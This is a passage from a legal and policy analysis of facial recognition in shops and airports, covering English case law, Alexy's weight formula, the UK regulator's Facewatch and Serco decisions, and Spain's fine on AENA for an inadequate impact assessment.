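The English ruling is also narrower than its best-known phrase suggests. The judges had already found the deployments unlawful, so they did not need to decide proportionality, and Bridges' lawyers made no submissions on less intrusive alternatives. In paragraph 140, the court accepted that it may be right to count everyone affected when the challenge is to a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, but Bridges had complained only about two particular days. A regulator who investigates a shop examines the whole system over months or years, which is much closer to a general measure. The deployments Bridges challenged were also brief and covered a small area, whereas a supermarket's cameras can run whenever the shop is open.

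Later English law has not settled the matter. On 21 April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) rejected a challenge to the London police's facial recognition policy. Shaun Thompson had brought it with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, after the software matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

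The two judges repeated that weighing the impact was a matter of "judgment not multiplication", this time in a case about a general policy. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges made this point only while considering how precise the policy had to be. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in the London borough of Croydon, the closest police equivalent to a shop's cameras. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the court never examined whether the scanning was necessary, and reports that Thompson intends to appeal.

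Police figures give some idea of what judges would have to weigh. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras in a six-month pilot that led to 173 arrests, or one for about every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Anyone who follows *Bridges* can treat those 2,700 people as having lost almost nothing, while Kind or the Barcelona judges would count the intrusion on them as a large part of the harm.

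### Alexy's weight formula

"Judgement" is not much guidance for someone who has to decide whether a system may run. Robert Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, argues that weighing has a formal structure, just as applying a rule to a case does. Alexy, a German legal philosopher, writes the structure as a formula:

**W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)**

The top line concerns the right that a measure limits, here privacy. I₁ is how serious the intrusion is. A₁ is the right's abstract weight, or its importance before anyone looks at the facts. R₁ is how reliable the evidence of the intrusion is. The bottom line has the same three values for the competing aim, such as preventing violence, so I₂ is how much would be lost without the measure.

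Alexy rates seriousness as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). He rates the reliability of an assumption as 1 if it is certain or well supported, ½ if it is plausible, and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure fails. If it is below 1, the measure passes. A result of exactly 1 is a tie.

Scanning everyone in a shop to prevent serious assaults might be scored as a moderate intrusion (2) with a serious benefit (4). If privacy and safety have equal abstract weights, those weights cancel out. The scanning certainly takes place, so the reliability of the intrusion is 1. If the shop has good evidence that the system prevents assaults, the reliability of the benefit is also 1, the result is 2 ÷ (4 × 1) = ½, and the system passes. If the shop has little evidence, the reliability of the benefit is ¼, the result is 2 ÷ (4 × ¼) = 2, and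 the system fails.

The table shows what happens when the rating of the intrusion changes as well. The benefit is 4 throughout.

| Intrusion | Benefit well proved (1) | Benefit plausible (½) | Benefit barely supported (¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | ¼: passes | ½: passes | 1: tie |
| Moderate (2) | ½: passes | 1: tie | 2: fails |
| Serious (4) | 1: tie | 2: fails | 4: fails |

The formula helps show that weak evidence on suitability weakens the case for a system again at the last step. A shop with a controlled trial, even a flawed one like Foodstuffs North Island's, might claim a value of ½ or more. A shop relying on a supplier's claim of "up to 70%" would probably get ¼ at most.

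The formula has no term for the number of people scanned, so the disagreement over *Bridges* becomes one about how to rate the intrusion. If the intrusion is rated light however many people are scanned, a shop preventing serious assaults always passes, even with poor evidence. If scanning a whole town's shoppers makes the intrusion moderate, that shop fails when its evidence is poor.

A tie between a shop's gain and the loss of privacy is also hard to resolve. Alexy gives the legislature discretion in such cases, and Alexy (2014) discusses this further in work on "formal principles", which include respect for what an elected parliament decides. That reasoning doesn't obviously extend to a supermarket. The Australian tribunal in effect resolved any tie in Bunnings's favour by asking whether the company's view was reasonably open. In Spain, the question of a tie doesn't arise if no statute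 authorises the company's scanning.

### Whether privacy and safety can be measured on one scale

Many lawyers think the formula implies more precision than anyone can have. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared one such exercise to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Philosophers call this problem incommensurability. The two things have no common unit, so no calculation can establish that one outweighs the other.

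Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, made the objection in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009). He argued that the language of weights makes a moral choice look like a neutral measurement and turns a right into one more interest to trade against others, when rights exist partly to rule out some trades. On that view, the Mercadona case depends on whether a company may subject people who have done nothing wrong to identification at all, and estimates of prevented robberies don't answer that.

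Francisco Urbina argues in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) that balancing can't be done if it means finding the greater overall quantity of value, because privacy and safety have no common measure. If it only means thinking carefully about everything that matters, he argues, judges can do it, but it gives them hardly any legal guidance. The English court's appeal to judgement in *Bridges* looks like an example of this second kind of balancing.

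Other critics concentrate on the arithmetic. *Alexy's Theory of Proportionality*, a critical study of the formula, warns that people can enter whichever numbers produce the result they want. The German jurist Thomas Riehm objects that Alexy does not make clear how he constructed his scale. If the three grades of seriousness were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the moderate intrusion with a plausible benefit would give 2 ÷ (3 × ½), or about 1.3, and the same system would fail instead of tying.

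Alexy replies that the numbers only stand for judgements, which people can support with reasons. His standard example is the health warning on cigarette packets. Requiring one interferes lightly with a tobacco company's freedom to trade, while the health risks of smoking are serious. Few people find either rating hard to understand or doubt that health should prevail, even though health and commercial freedom have no common unit. In his view, they are comparable because a constitution protects both, so a judge can ask how much each matters under that constitution.

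This reply is convincing for extreme cases. Most people would accept a scan lasting a few milliseconds to prevent a probable stabbing, and would reject a permanent database of shoppers to save a few stolen sandwiches. The reply helps less with the cases in between, which include most retail cases, because people disagree about the ratings. *Bridges* and the Australian tribunal's Bunnings decision both concerned systems that deleted data almost instantly, yet the English judges called the impact negligible and the tribunal called the intrusion significant.

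Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, agrees in *Proportionality* (2012) that a judge can't weigh privacy as a whole against safety as a whole. But he says the judge only needs to compare the extra benefit a measure brings with the extra harm it does to the right it limits. He measures both by their marginal social importance. A critic like Urbina can fairly respond that comparing social importance requires a scale, just as comparing privacy and safety did.

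A company can at least investigate what Barak's version requires. Mercadona could have compared its cameras with a milder arrangement, such as posting guards with photographs of the banned people at the shops concerned. It would then have had to show how many more of those people the cameras kept out, and what harm they would otherwise have done. That benefit would be weighed against the scanning of every other customer and employee in 48 shops, which the guards would have avoided. Mercadona told the Barcelona court that its earlier measures had failed, but the failure of busy shop staff to recognise a few faces is weak evidence of what a guard with only that task would have achieved.

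## Safeguards as a condition of approval: the UK and Facewatch

Bunnings and Kmart had both switched off their systems by the time Kind ruled on them. Facewatch's system was still running when the ICO investigated, so it could ask for changes and then decide whether they were enough. The ICO found breaches in February 2022 and closed the case thirteen months later without a penalty.

### A watchlist that shops share

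In July 2022 the campaign group Big Brother Watch filed a legal complaint with the ICO against Facewatch and one of its customers, the supermarket group Southern Co-op. Big Brother Watch (2023) objected that the system made a biometric profile of every visitor, and that shop employees decided who went on the watchlist. Facewatch's list, unlike Mercadona's, could include people with no conviction or court order against them.

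The complaint also said that Facewatch shared accusations with other subscribers within eight miles in London and within 46 miles in very rural areas, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post that summarises the complaint. Staff could report incidents up to two years old, under categories that included "urban explorer" and "other".

A circle with an eight-mile radius covers about 200 square miles, a third of Greater London. Suppose it contains 40 subscribing shops. If one of them lists a violent thief, the other 39 can keep him out too. But if it lists an innocent woman, she may have to leave any of the 40, and staff in the other 39 have only a photograph and a line of text about her. Sharing the list increases both the benefit and the harm without improving the evidence behind any entry. The New Zealand supermarkets avoided this problem by keeping a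 separate list for each store.

The ICO's findings supported much of Big Brother Watch's complaint, and the group later said that they vindicated it. However, the ICO had reached those findings five months before the group filed the complaint.

### The breaches and the repairs

The ICO told Facewatch that it had breached eight provisions. In the ICO's view, the company had not handled data lawfully, fairly and openly, had not kept its use of data to a limited purpose, and had stored data for too long. The company also lacked a lawful basis under Article 6, had breached the rules on biometric data, on data about alleged crimes and on the protection of children, and had not met the UK's condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts.

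The ICO accepted that Facewatch and its subscribers had a legitimate interest in preventing crime, but objected that the company had "failed to balance" that interest against the rights of the people it scanned. A company can often fix such a failure by collecting less data about people or treating them more carefully.

Facewatch sent the ICO further information in March and November 2022. In its March 2023 outcome letter, the regulator welcomed steps that the company had taken or would take, but it blacked out all of them in the public copy. ICO (2024) explained that Facewatch had provided the information in confidence and that the law prevented the regulator from disclosing it.

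Some of the changes are public. Bonner wrote that Facewatch had begun to focus on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, had appointed a data protection officer, and was keeping vulnerable people off the watchlist. According to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*, an ICO official also told the New York Times about more signs, fewer alerts and a smaller pool of offenders whose details the shops shared.

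The changes to the watchlist probably did the most good. Suppose a list has 300 names, and the worst 100 people on it cause two thirds of the harm. Removing the other 200 people, some of whom may have done nothing, spares them from alerts and keeps most of the benefit. But none of the published changes reduced the number of shoppers the cameras scan.

The ICO also left several recommendations unredacted. It advised Facewatch to audit its policies, to review its impact assessment and privacy policy regularly, and to write down its data protection officer's procedures in case the officer left. This advice is sensible for almost any company, so it does little to explain why Facewatch could continue.

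Kmart lost on the question of whether something less intrusive would do, and the ICO has never published its answer to that question for Facewatch. In July 2023 someone asked the regulator how it had judged the scanning necessary when shops could use ordinary CCTV or security guards. ICO (2023) confirmed that Facewatch relied on the substantial public interest exception, but withheld the assessment, partly because it contained legal advice and partly to protect other investigations. Very little of the reasoning is public, so another shop can't work out which safeguards it would need.

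The secrecy also makes it harder to answer a complaint about political pressure. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office accused of lobbying for Facewatch* describes emails in which Home Office officials told the ICO that the policing minister, Chris Philp, would write to the commissioner if the investigation did not favour Facewatch. The emails show that officials applied pressure, but not that it changed the ICO's decision.

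### The limits of the approval

Facewatch announced that the ICO had found it "fully compliant with UK Data Protection law", and put the regulator's logo on a banner at a trade event. On 16 May 2023 Emma Bate, a legal director at the ICO, told the company that its statements were misleading. She described the outcome as a "limited judgement" about one aspect of the product at a moment in time, and warned that the Commissioner might take a different view if the product evolved. Facewatch apologised and deleted the material. Six days later the ICO added a line to Bonner's post clarifying that it had not given blanket approval.

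Big Brother Watch thought the regulator should have done more than give advice after so many breaches, and pointed to the fine on Mercadona under nearly the same law. But Spain, unlike the UK, had no statute that Mercadona could rely on, which weakens the comparison. The group's better argument is that a company has little reason to get its system right before launch if it can wait for the regulator to find the faults and then correct them without penalty.

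However, an order to stop would have ended a service that the ICO thought could be lawful, and Facewatch had cooperated throughout. The ICO also reserved the right to reopen the case if it received reports of further incidents.

The outcome was still a change from 2021. Mayer Brown's *ICO offers insight on its policy* (2021) quotes the then commissioner as "deeply concerned" that organisations might use live facial recognition inappropriately or recklessly. According to Local Government Lawyer, none of the organisations her office had investigated could fully justify using it, and all of them stopped or decided not to go ahead.

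### Why Serco Leisure had to stop

In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning its employees' faces and fingerprints, and gave it three months to destroy the data it had no legal duty to keep. According to DLA Piper, the scanning began in May 2017 and affected 2,283 people. The case began when an ICO employee noticed the scanner at one of the leisure centres, according to the law firm TLT's note *Biometric data and the impact of the ICO's latest Enforcement Notice*.

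Serco needed to record who had worked and for how long so that it could pay them. It told the ICO that some staff had abused sign-in sheets and ID cards. The regulator replied that Serco had not shown widespread abuse and could have disciplined the people responsible. The ICO's announcement listed ID cards and fobs as less intrusive alternatives (ICO, 2024).

An employee clocking in is willing to identify herself, so a card can do nearly everything a face scanner does. The scanner's main extra benefit is that it stops a colleague from clocking in for her. The strongest reason for treating shops differently is that a banned shoplifter will not identify himself at the door, so a shop has no equally simple substitute.

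Serco's employees also had little chance to refuse. TLT reports that Serco told them it "expected" them to use the scanners and that they could be disciplined if they did not. A shopper who dislikes the cameras can usually go elsewhere, while an employee would have to risk her job. Shoppers have fewer alternatives as more supermarkets install cameras, and the shops' own staff are in the same position as Serco's employees.

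Serco said that it had consulted its employees, who had received the system well, and that external lawyers had told it the scanning was allowed, according to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*. Staff approval doesn't count for much if employees think they could lose pay by refusing. TLT notes that Serco weighed its own interests against its employees' only after it had installed the scanners and the ICO had begun investigating.

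Serco scanned far fewer people than Facewatch's customers do, and every scan served its purpose, because Serco wanted to record every employee's attendance. Serco would have done much better if these cases had been decided by the number of uninvolved people scanned, but it lost mainly because the scanning was unnecessary. Faster deletion or stronger security would not have changed the outcome, because Serco could still have used cards instead.

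DLA Piper thinks an employer could rely on consent if employees could clock in another way without being disadvantaged. Shops can't use this safeguard because the people they most want to recognise would opt out.

### What fast deletion protects

Bunnings' average deletion time of 4.17 milliseconds helped it before the tribunal, but Mercadona's promise to delete faces in 0.3 seconds did not prevent a ruling against it. The gap between those times matters little, as we can see by calculating the average number of faces in a system at once. This equals the number arriving each second multiplied by the number of seconds the system keeps each one.

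Suppose a shop has 2,000 visitors spread evenly over a 12-hour day. That is one every 21.6 seconds, or 0.046 a second.

| How long the shop keeps each face | Average number held at any moment |
|---|---|
| 4.17 milliseconds (Bunnings' trial) | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 seconds (Mercadona's claim) | 0.014 |
| 2 seconds (Bunnings' planned limit) | 0.09 |
| 5 days | 10,000 |

A hacker who copied the data at a random moment would find a shopper's face about once in 5,000 attempts at the first deletion speed and once in 72 at the second. Both risks are small, so deletion time does not explain why Bunnings won and Mercadona lost. Even the two-second limit that Bunnings now plans is much closer to its old system's deletion time than to that of a system that stores faces for days.

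The five-day row is based on Facewatch. SmarterArticles reports that Nick Fisher, speaking for the company in 2022, said it held ordinary shoppers' images for five days. These may have been photographs without templates, but software can compute a template from a photograph later. The period may also have changed since 2022, and the redactions could cover that change. If it did not change, the UK regulator closed its case on a system that kept people's images more than a million times longer than Mercadona said it would.

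Deleting data after seconds instead of days is a safeguard because it prevents a thief from stealing a large collection of faces and makes it harder for the shop to use them for something else, such as tracking how often people visit. It therefore reduces the intrusion on the great majority of shoppers, though the system still checks each of them.

But quick deletion protects only people the software does not match. The system keeps the data of anyone it flags, and staff may search, question or throw out those people. People who are flagged depend on other safeguards, such as a high standard of evidence for adding someone to the list, a careful human check, and a quick way to correct mistakes.

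Byron Long's case suggests that Facewatch's safeguards for these people were still inadequate two years after the ICO closed its investigation. In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. SmarterArticles reports that CCTV showed he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. Facewatch blamed human error.

Even if the accusation had been true, it concerned a single £75 theft, which is hard to call repeat offending or, in most people's eyes, a significant offence. Either the shop did not follow the rule Bonner described, or the rule allows more than his wording suggests. The ICO could find out which by checking the evidence for a random sample of recent entries.

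Telling people they are on the list would also help. Ian Clayton, whom Home Bargains wrongly ejected in 2026, learned what Facewatch held about him only by making a subject access request, a formal demand for a copy of one's own data. A shop can hand a notice to someone it is banning in person, though it can't notify a thief whose name it doesn't know.

### British rules at the end of 2026

The ICO sounds more sympathetic to shops than it did in 2021. In April 2025 it told reporters that retailers have a legitimate interest in using facial recognition to prevent crime, according to Biometric Update's *UK sees mixed messages on facial recognition in retail*. In *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime*, published in July 2026, it acknowledged a feeling among retailers that the law was not on their side and promised to address it. It also repeated that facial recognition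 in public places faces a "high bar".

The ICO published guidance for small shops on the same day. *Using personal information to protect your business from crime* allows facial recognition if a shop can show that scanning is necessary and proportionate, has considered alternatives, and decides case by case who goes on the watchlist. The shop also has to complete a detailed impact assessment and put up clear signs.

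The guidance includes a less intrusive way to enforce a ban. If a customer attacks a cashier, the owner of a small shop could put the customer's photograph behind the counter, where only staff can see it, and review it after a set period, perhaps three months. This affects one person, whereas facial recognition scans everyone who comes in. It would work less well in a large supermarket with hundreds of barred people and changing shifts, but a chain should be able to explain why photographs are not enough.

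The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a lawful basis called "recognised legitimate interest", which covers a short list of purposes including preventing and detecting crime. An organisation that relies on it must still show that using the data is necessary, but no longer has to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. The ICO confirms that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

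That removes the balancing step only from Article 6. A shop that scans faces must still satisfy Article 9, which usually means showing that the scanning is necessary, and meet a further condition to use data about alleged crimes. In its guidance for small shops, the ICO suggests the new basis for warning colleagues about an offender. For facial recognition, it tells shops only to identify "an appropriate lawful basis" and still requires them to show proportionality.

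The change could affect a future case like Facewatch's. The ICO's central criticism in 2022 was that Facewatch had not balanced its legitimate interests against people's rights. A company using the new basis could reply that Article 6 no longer requires this balancing. The ICO would then have to make the same criticism under Article 9 or the general duty to treat people fairly, and the result might depend on how much balancing a court thinks the word "necessary" requires.

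The government is also writing new rules, mainly for the police. In December 2025, the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) proposed leaving shops under existing data protection law. Ministers would, however, consider whether businesses should have "due regard" to the new framework. The ICO supported specific legislation for the police and asked for stricter proportionality tests, according to MLex's *UK police facial-recognition use needs tighter rules, privacy watchdog says* (2026).

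In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use. The Police Reform Bill would also cover limited safeguarding uses in England and Wales, and the government plans a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). That code's value to shoppers will depend largely on whether shops have to follow it.

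*Two Cameras, Two Rules* (Page, 2026) criticises the decision to treat private and police facial recognition separately, and Page's consultation response proposed common standards for public spaces. His case has become stronger because the two systems are starting to connect. In July, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company planned to notify officers about four seconds after a listed person entered a shop. In October, according to SmarterArticles, Facewatch began testing Facewatch Live, which assembles incident reports, CCTV and witness statements into case files for police forces. Facewatch has not named the forces taking part.

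Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) warns that the company can send a person's photo without their knowledge. An accusation by shop staff could therefore bring a police response against someone the police had not put on a watchlist of their own. Reporting crime is legitimate, and officers may well check the evidence before they act, but a false accusation now has more serious consequences than when the ICO closed its case. This is the kind of change to the product that Bate said might lead the Commissioner to take a different view.

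It is unclear whether the ICO is looking at Facewatch again. In April 2026 the ICO refused to confirm or deny that it had corresponded with the company in the previous twelve months (ICO, 2026). In February, asked whether it was tracking the use of facial recognition cameras, it had replied that it held no information (ICO, 2026).

SmarterArticles reports that Sainsbury's is extending Facewatch from 55 stores to more than 200 by Christmas 2026, after a claimed 46% fall in logged incidents. Tesco plans to use facial recognition on recorded images in about 3,000 stores, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). Searching recordings after an incident may be less intrusive than live scanning because it need not involve an alert at the door. How intrusive it is depends on whether the software makes face templates of everyone in the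 footage or only of a suspect, and on how long Tesco keeps those templates.

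## Judging a system before it is switched on

Facewatch fixed its breaches after the ICO found them, when its cameras were already running in shops. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, in both European and British law, anyone planning to use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk must first look for such faults by carrying out an impact assessment. The AEPD imposed the largest fine in its history for a breach of that article, over an airport system that passengers had volunteered to use.

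### What an assessment must contain

Article 35 automatically treats some uses of data as high-risk, including large-scale use of special category data. National regulators also publish lists of uses that need an assessment, and the AEPD's list includes identifying people by their biometric data. A chain that scans every shopper therefore has to carry out an assessment.

The assessment must contain at least:

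- a systematic description of what the organisation will do with the data, and why
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
- the measures planned to deal with those risks.

The part on necessity and proportionality applies the same test that the shops faced later. *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), from Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, describes the AEPD's standard template for the document, which covers suitability, less harmful alternatives and balance. To complete the document, Kmart would have had to answer Kind's questions before buying any cameras, instead of three years after switching them off.

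In the part on risks, the library director might write that a guard could see a visitor's medicines or pick on teenagers, and plan for a private table and some training. She could do all of this well without asking whether magnetic tags would make the searches unnecessary. The risk part is also more comfortable to write, because the answer to a risk is usually another safeguard, while an honest answer about necessity can end the project.

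Under Article 36, an organisation must consult the regulator before it starts if the assessment shows that the risk would still be high after the planned safeguards. The regulator has eight weeks to reply, and can take six more if the project is complex. If it thinks the plan would break the law, it must give written advice and can use its other powers, including a ban. It doesn't issue a licence, so a company can't treat the lack of a reply as approval.

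The company itself decides how much risk remains. A company that understates this risk will conclude that it doesn't need to consult anyone, so the companies that consult under Article 36 are mostly those that are candid about their risks.

Australian law formally requires less. When Bunnings and Kmart installed their systems, federal government agencies had to assess high-risk projects, but the Privacy Act did not explicitly require this of companies. It did require them to take reasonable steps to set up practices and systems that would keep them within the law, and Bunnings lost on governance because it fell short of this. Shops have no duty to consult Kind's office before deployment, so Bunnings could simply inform it of the 2027 rollout.

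### What AENA did

AENA, Spain's partly state-owned airport operator, wanted passengers to get through airports faster. A kiosk photographed those who signed up and linked their faces to their identity documents and boarding passes. They could then pass security, drop off bags and board by looking at a camera. Everyone else continued to show documents.

AENA ran biometric boarding trials at Menorca, Madrid and Barcelona airports from 2019 to June 2022. The trials registered more than 62,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. AENA launched the system at eight airports in October 2023 and stopped it in June 2024. The AEPD fined AENA in November 2025.

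The AEPD fined Aena €10,043,002 for one breach of Article 35, according to AEPD's *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026* (2026) in the state gazette, where the AEPD has to publish any fine on a company above €1 million. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Aena, S.M.E., S.A* gives the same amount and dates the decision to 6 November 2025. The marketing news site PPC Land instead reports €1.8 million, made up of two penalties of €900,000 for breaches of Articles 6 and 14. It also mentions a €1.8 million fine on the data broker Informa D&B, and probably confused the two. Article 14 covers data that an organisation gets from someone other than the person concerned, which fits a data broker much better than a kiosk where passengers register themselves.

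PPC Land's account of the decision is otherwise the most detailed, and it agrees with the Spanish press on the main dates. AENA consulted the AEPD on 23 January 2020 about the pilots at Menorca and Madrid, and again that November, acknowledging both times that the risk was high. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) reports the agency's view that AENA never corrected the shortcomings that had been found.

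The clearest example is AENA's response to the AEPD's suggestion of reading passengers' national identity cards with a contactless reader instead. In its June 2021 assessment for Barcelona, AENA accepted that this would identify people just as well, but rejected it because it would not speed up passenger flow in the way the project intended.

Speed is a legitimate aim for an airport, but AENA needed to show how much time facial recognition would save. If checking a card took six seconds longer than scanning a face at each of three checkpoints, facial recognition would save 18 seconds per passenger, and AENA would have had to explain why that justified keeping a database of faces. AENA could have measured part of this difference without scanning any faces, by timing passengers at one gate fitted with card readers.

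The AEPD also faulted AENA for relying entirely on GESTIONA, the agency's own assessment software, and for not identifying which risks still lacked safeguards. AENA had not planned when to review the assessment, what changes would trigger a review or who would do it. According to Fox Rothschild's *10 Million EUR Fine Demonstrates Scope of Effort Needed for DPIAs* (2025), the system stored more data than a manual check, including face templates and details from passengers' documents. The law firm also says AENA failed to deal properly with the risks to individuals or with alternatives such as regular ID checks.

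AENA argued that it had completed assessments before each programme began, that each pilot was a separate project, that passengers had given informed consent, and that no data had leaked. The AEPD replied that all the pilots had the same purpose and procedure. It accepted consent as a ground for using biometric data under Article 9, but held that consent does not remove the duty to assess. Deployers therefore cannot rely on consent alone. A passenger who agrees to a face scan is in no position to find out whether the operator has considered a card reader.

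AENA described its breach as the supposed infringement of a "formal obligation". That is partly fair, since the passengers were volunteers and nobody's data leaked. But judged by harm to the public, its fine is hard to reconcile with Mercadona's. AENA's fine is more than three times the one the AEPD originally set for Mercadona, whose customers had no choice, and Mercadona's poor assessment accounted for only part of the €1.15 million it owed for lesser breaches. The GDPR caps fines for breaching Article 35 at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the AEPD could exceed €10 million only because AENA's turnover is so large.

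But AENA's failure went beyond paperwork, because it had known since 2020 that it had to show the system was necessary, and three years later it extended the system to eight airports without having done so. The law firm CMS gives the same reason for the fine, which replaced a €10 million penalty against Google as Spain's largest.

The regulator was also slow to act. It learned of the project in January 2020, and Article 36 would have let it order AENA to stop, but it did not order the suspension until November 2025, 17 months after AENA had halted the system. An organisation that consults, hears objections and then runs its system for years without interference may well conclude that the objections were not serious.

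AENA announced on 25 November 2025 that it would go to court and hoped to restart the programme as soon as possible. No judgment appears to have followed, so the fine stands for now but may not be final.

### Getting to see the assessment

An individual passenger and Fundación Éticas, a non-profit in Barcelona, filed the complaint against AENA. In June 2022 the foundation had asked AENA for its impact assessment, offering to accept a copy without the confidential parts. AENA refused, saying that competitors could copy its system and that disclosure could endanger airport security.

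The transparency council rejected both arguments in April 2023 and gave AENA ten working days to hand over the assessment. It reasoned that an impact assessment deals with risks to people and need not contain technical secrets. It also found an undoubted public interest in access, because the law requires these assessments only where the risk is high. The AEPD recommends in its guidance that organisations publish the parts that would help the public trust a system.

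The AEPD was less open about its own file. When someone requested the file after the fine, the agency refused on grounds of public security, commercial interests and professional secrecy, the same grounds that AENA had used in 2022. A complete case file contains more sensitive material than an assessment, such as equipment locations and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and the AEPD has published the decision itself. But in its *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, the agency also said that it had neither written nor commissioned any report or study on the system. Unless it meant "report" in a narrow sense, that is a strange answer, because AENA had formally consulted it twice about the project.

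### Who holds the template

In May 2024, a month before AENA stopped, the European Data Protection Board gave an opinion on using facial recognition to speed up airport queues. The board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, compared four designs. Balajawahar (2024) sorts them in a table by where the template is stored and who controls it.

| Where the template is stored | Who controls access | Type of matching | The board's view |
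|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | The passenger | One-to-one | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
| In an airport database, encrypted | The passenger, who holds the key | One-to-one | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
| In an airport database | The airport operator | One-to-many | Not compatible with the GDPR |
| In the cloud | The airline | One-to-many | Not compatible with the GDPR |

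A passenger whose phone stores her facial template might present it as a QR code at the checkpoint, where a camera compares it with her face. EDPB (2024) thought that her active involvement, her sole control of the template and prompt deletion after the match could offset the intrusion. According to eucrim, a European law journal, the board expects an impact assessment, among other safeguards, even for the acceptable designs.

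The ranking makes sense if one considers what a thief could get. Someone who broke into a central database of AENA's pilot users, and could decrypt it, would have the face templates of all 62,000. If passengers kept their own templates, the thief would need to steal 62,000 phones to get them all. If the airport stored the templates but each passenger held her own key, the thief could not read the stolen data without the keys. Pearl Cohen's *EDPB opinion on facial recognition in airports* adds the board's other main objection to central control, that staff or outsiders could identify passengers without authority.

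AENA's system stored templates centrally and compared each face against many, so it resembled the designs that the board rejected. AENA could have kept most of the convenience and avoided most of the risk by leaving the templates with the passengers. An assessment that compared different designs, as well as face scanning with ID cards, might have led AENA to choose that option.

The opinion covers only airport queues. Shops can't use the designs it prefers, because those rely on people bringing their own face template, which a banned customer won't do. A shop therefore has to justify its system without the safeguard the board valued most.

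### The assessments that the shops didn't make

Bunnings, Kmart and Mercadona all fell short on assessment, with different consequences.

Mercadona had an assessment, but it left out the employees whom the cameras would scan every working day. An assessor must first describe who is affected, because the rest of the assessment will not cover risks to anyone left out. Like AENA, Mercadona had approached the AEPD beforehand and launched despite its reservations.

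Bunnings had no written assessment, but it still persuaded the tribunal afterwards that its scanning was necessary. So in Australia a missing assessment is a separate breach, but a company with good evidence can still justify its scanning. In Spain an inadequate assessment was enough to formally halt AENA's system, whatever the merits of face scanning at airports.

Kmart's case is the clearest example of a missing assessment. In paragraph 125, Kind records that she had seen no planning documents and no privacy impact assessment, only the "compelling lived experience" of senior managers. Yet Kmart's own rules included minimum standards for facial recognition, dated 3 September 2020, from its parent company, Wesfarmers, which also owns Bunnings. The standards required a comparison of benefits and risks with those of reasonable alternatives, and a linked framework mentioned the views of customers,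 staff and regulators.

The standards came about ten weeks after Kmart switched on the system in its first store, but almost eleven months before it began adding the other 27. Kmart staff then filled in compliance checklists, dated from September 2021 to June 2022, which had a line for this comparison. They noted that the previous loss-prevention team "did not hand over any assessments" and that an assessment had been scheduled as part of a CCTV tender in early to mid-2022. Kind found no evidence that it took place (paragraphs 126 and 127). Kmart stopped using the system on 15 July 2022.

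Kmart had a good rule and a working procedure for checking whether anyone had followed it. Staff recorded the gap, but the scanning continued until the regulator intervened. Kmart lacked a rule against switching on the system in another store before the comparison was finished. In Europe, Article 35 supplies that rule by requiring the assessment before processing starts, though AENA's case suggests that a company can still meet it with a weak document.

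### Judging a decision by its results

Regulators who review a system after launch can see how it turned out, which the company could not know beforehand. Kind acknowledged in paragraph 135 that the figures showing how little fraud Kmart's system had prevented were available only after launch.

Results are a poor guide to whether a decision was reasonable. Suppose ten chains have the same evidence that a system has a 70% chance of working, take the same care, and switch it on. On average, three of them will get disappointing results. A regulator who judged by results would condemn those three and clear the other seven, though all ten made the same decision for the same reasons.

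Kind tried to avoid this by relying on the system's known limits, but part of her evidence for those limits also came late. She cited warnings in two staff guides, the earlier from November 2021, when the first store had been using the system for 17 months and the rollout was well under way. Kmart could probably have foreseen some of the limits in 2020, particularly any as obvious as customers carrying bags, but guides written in 2021 and 2022 don't prove that it did.

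Hindsight can also help a company. The tribunal relied partly on matches and early removals that Bunnings could learn about only by running the system. Some of that knowledge may have come from the two-month trial in the first store, and that part would fairly support the decision to extend the system to 62 more. The rest shows that the system turned out to be useful, but not whether Bunnings had good grounds at the start.

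AENA made the same complaint about standards rather than results. It said expectations for impact assessments had changed a great deal between 2019 and 2024, and that the AEPD should judge the documents by what people knew when AENA wrote them. The objection has some force, because the AEPD's reasoning draws on the European board's view that airports could speed up queues less intrusively, and the board published that view after AENA had finished its assessments. The objection is much weaker on the card reader, which the AEPD itself had raised with AENA.

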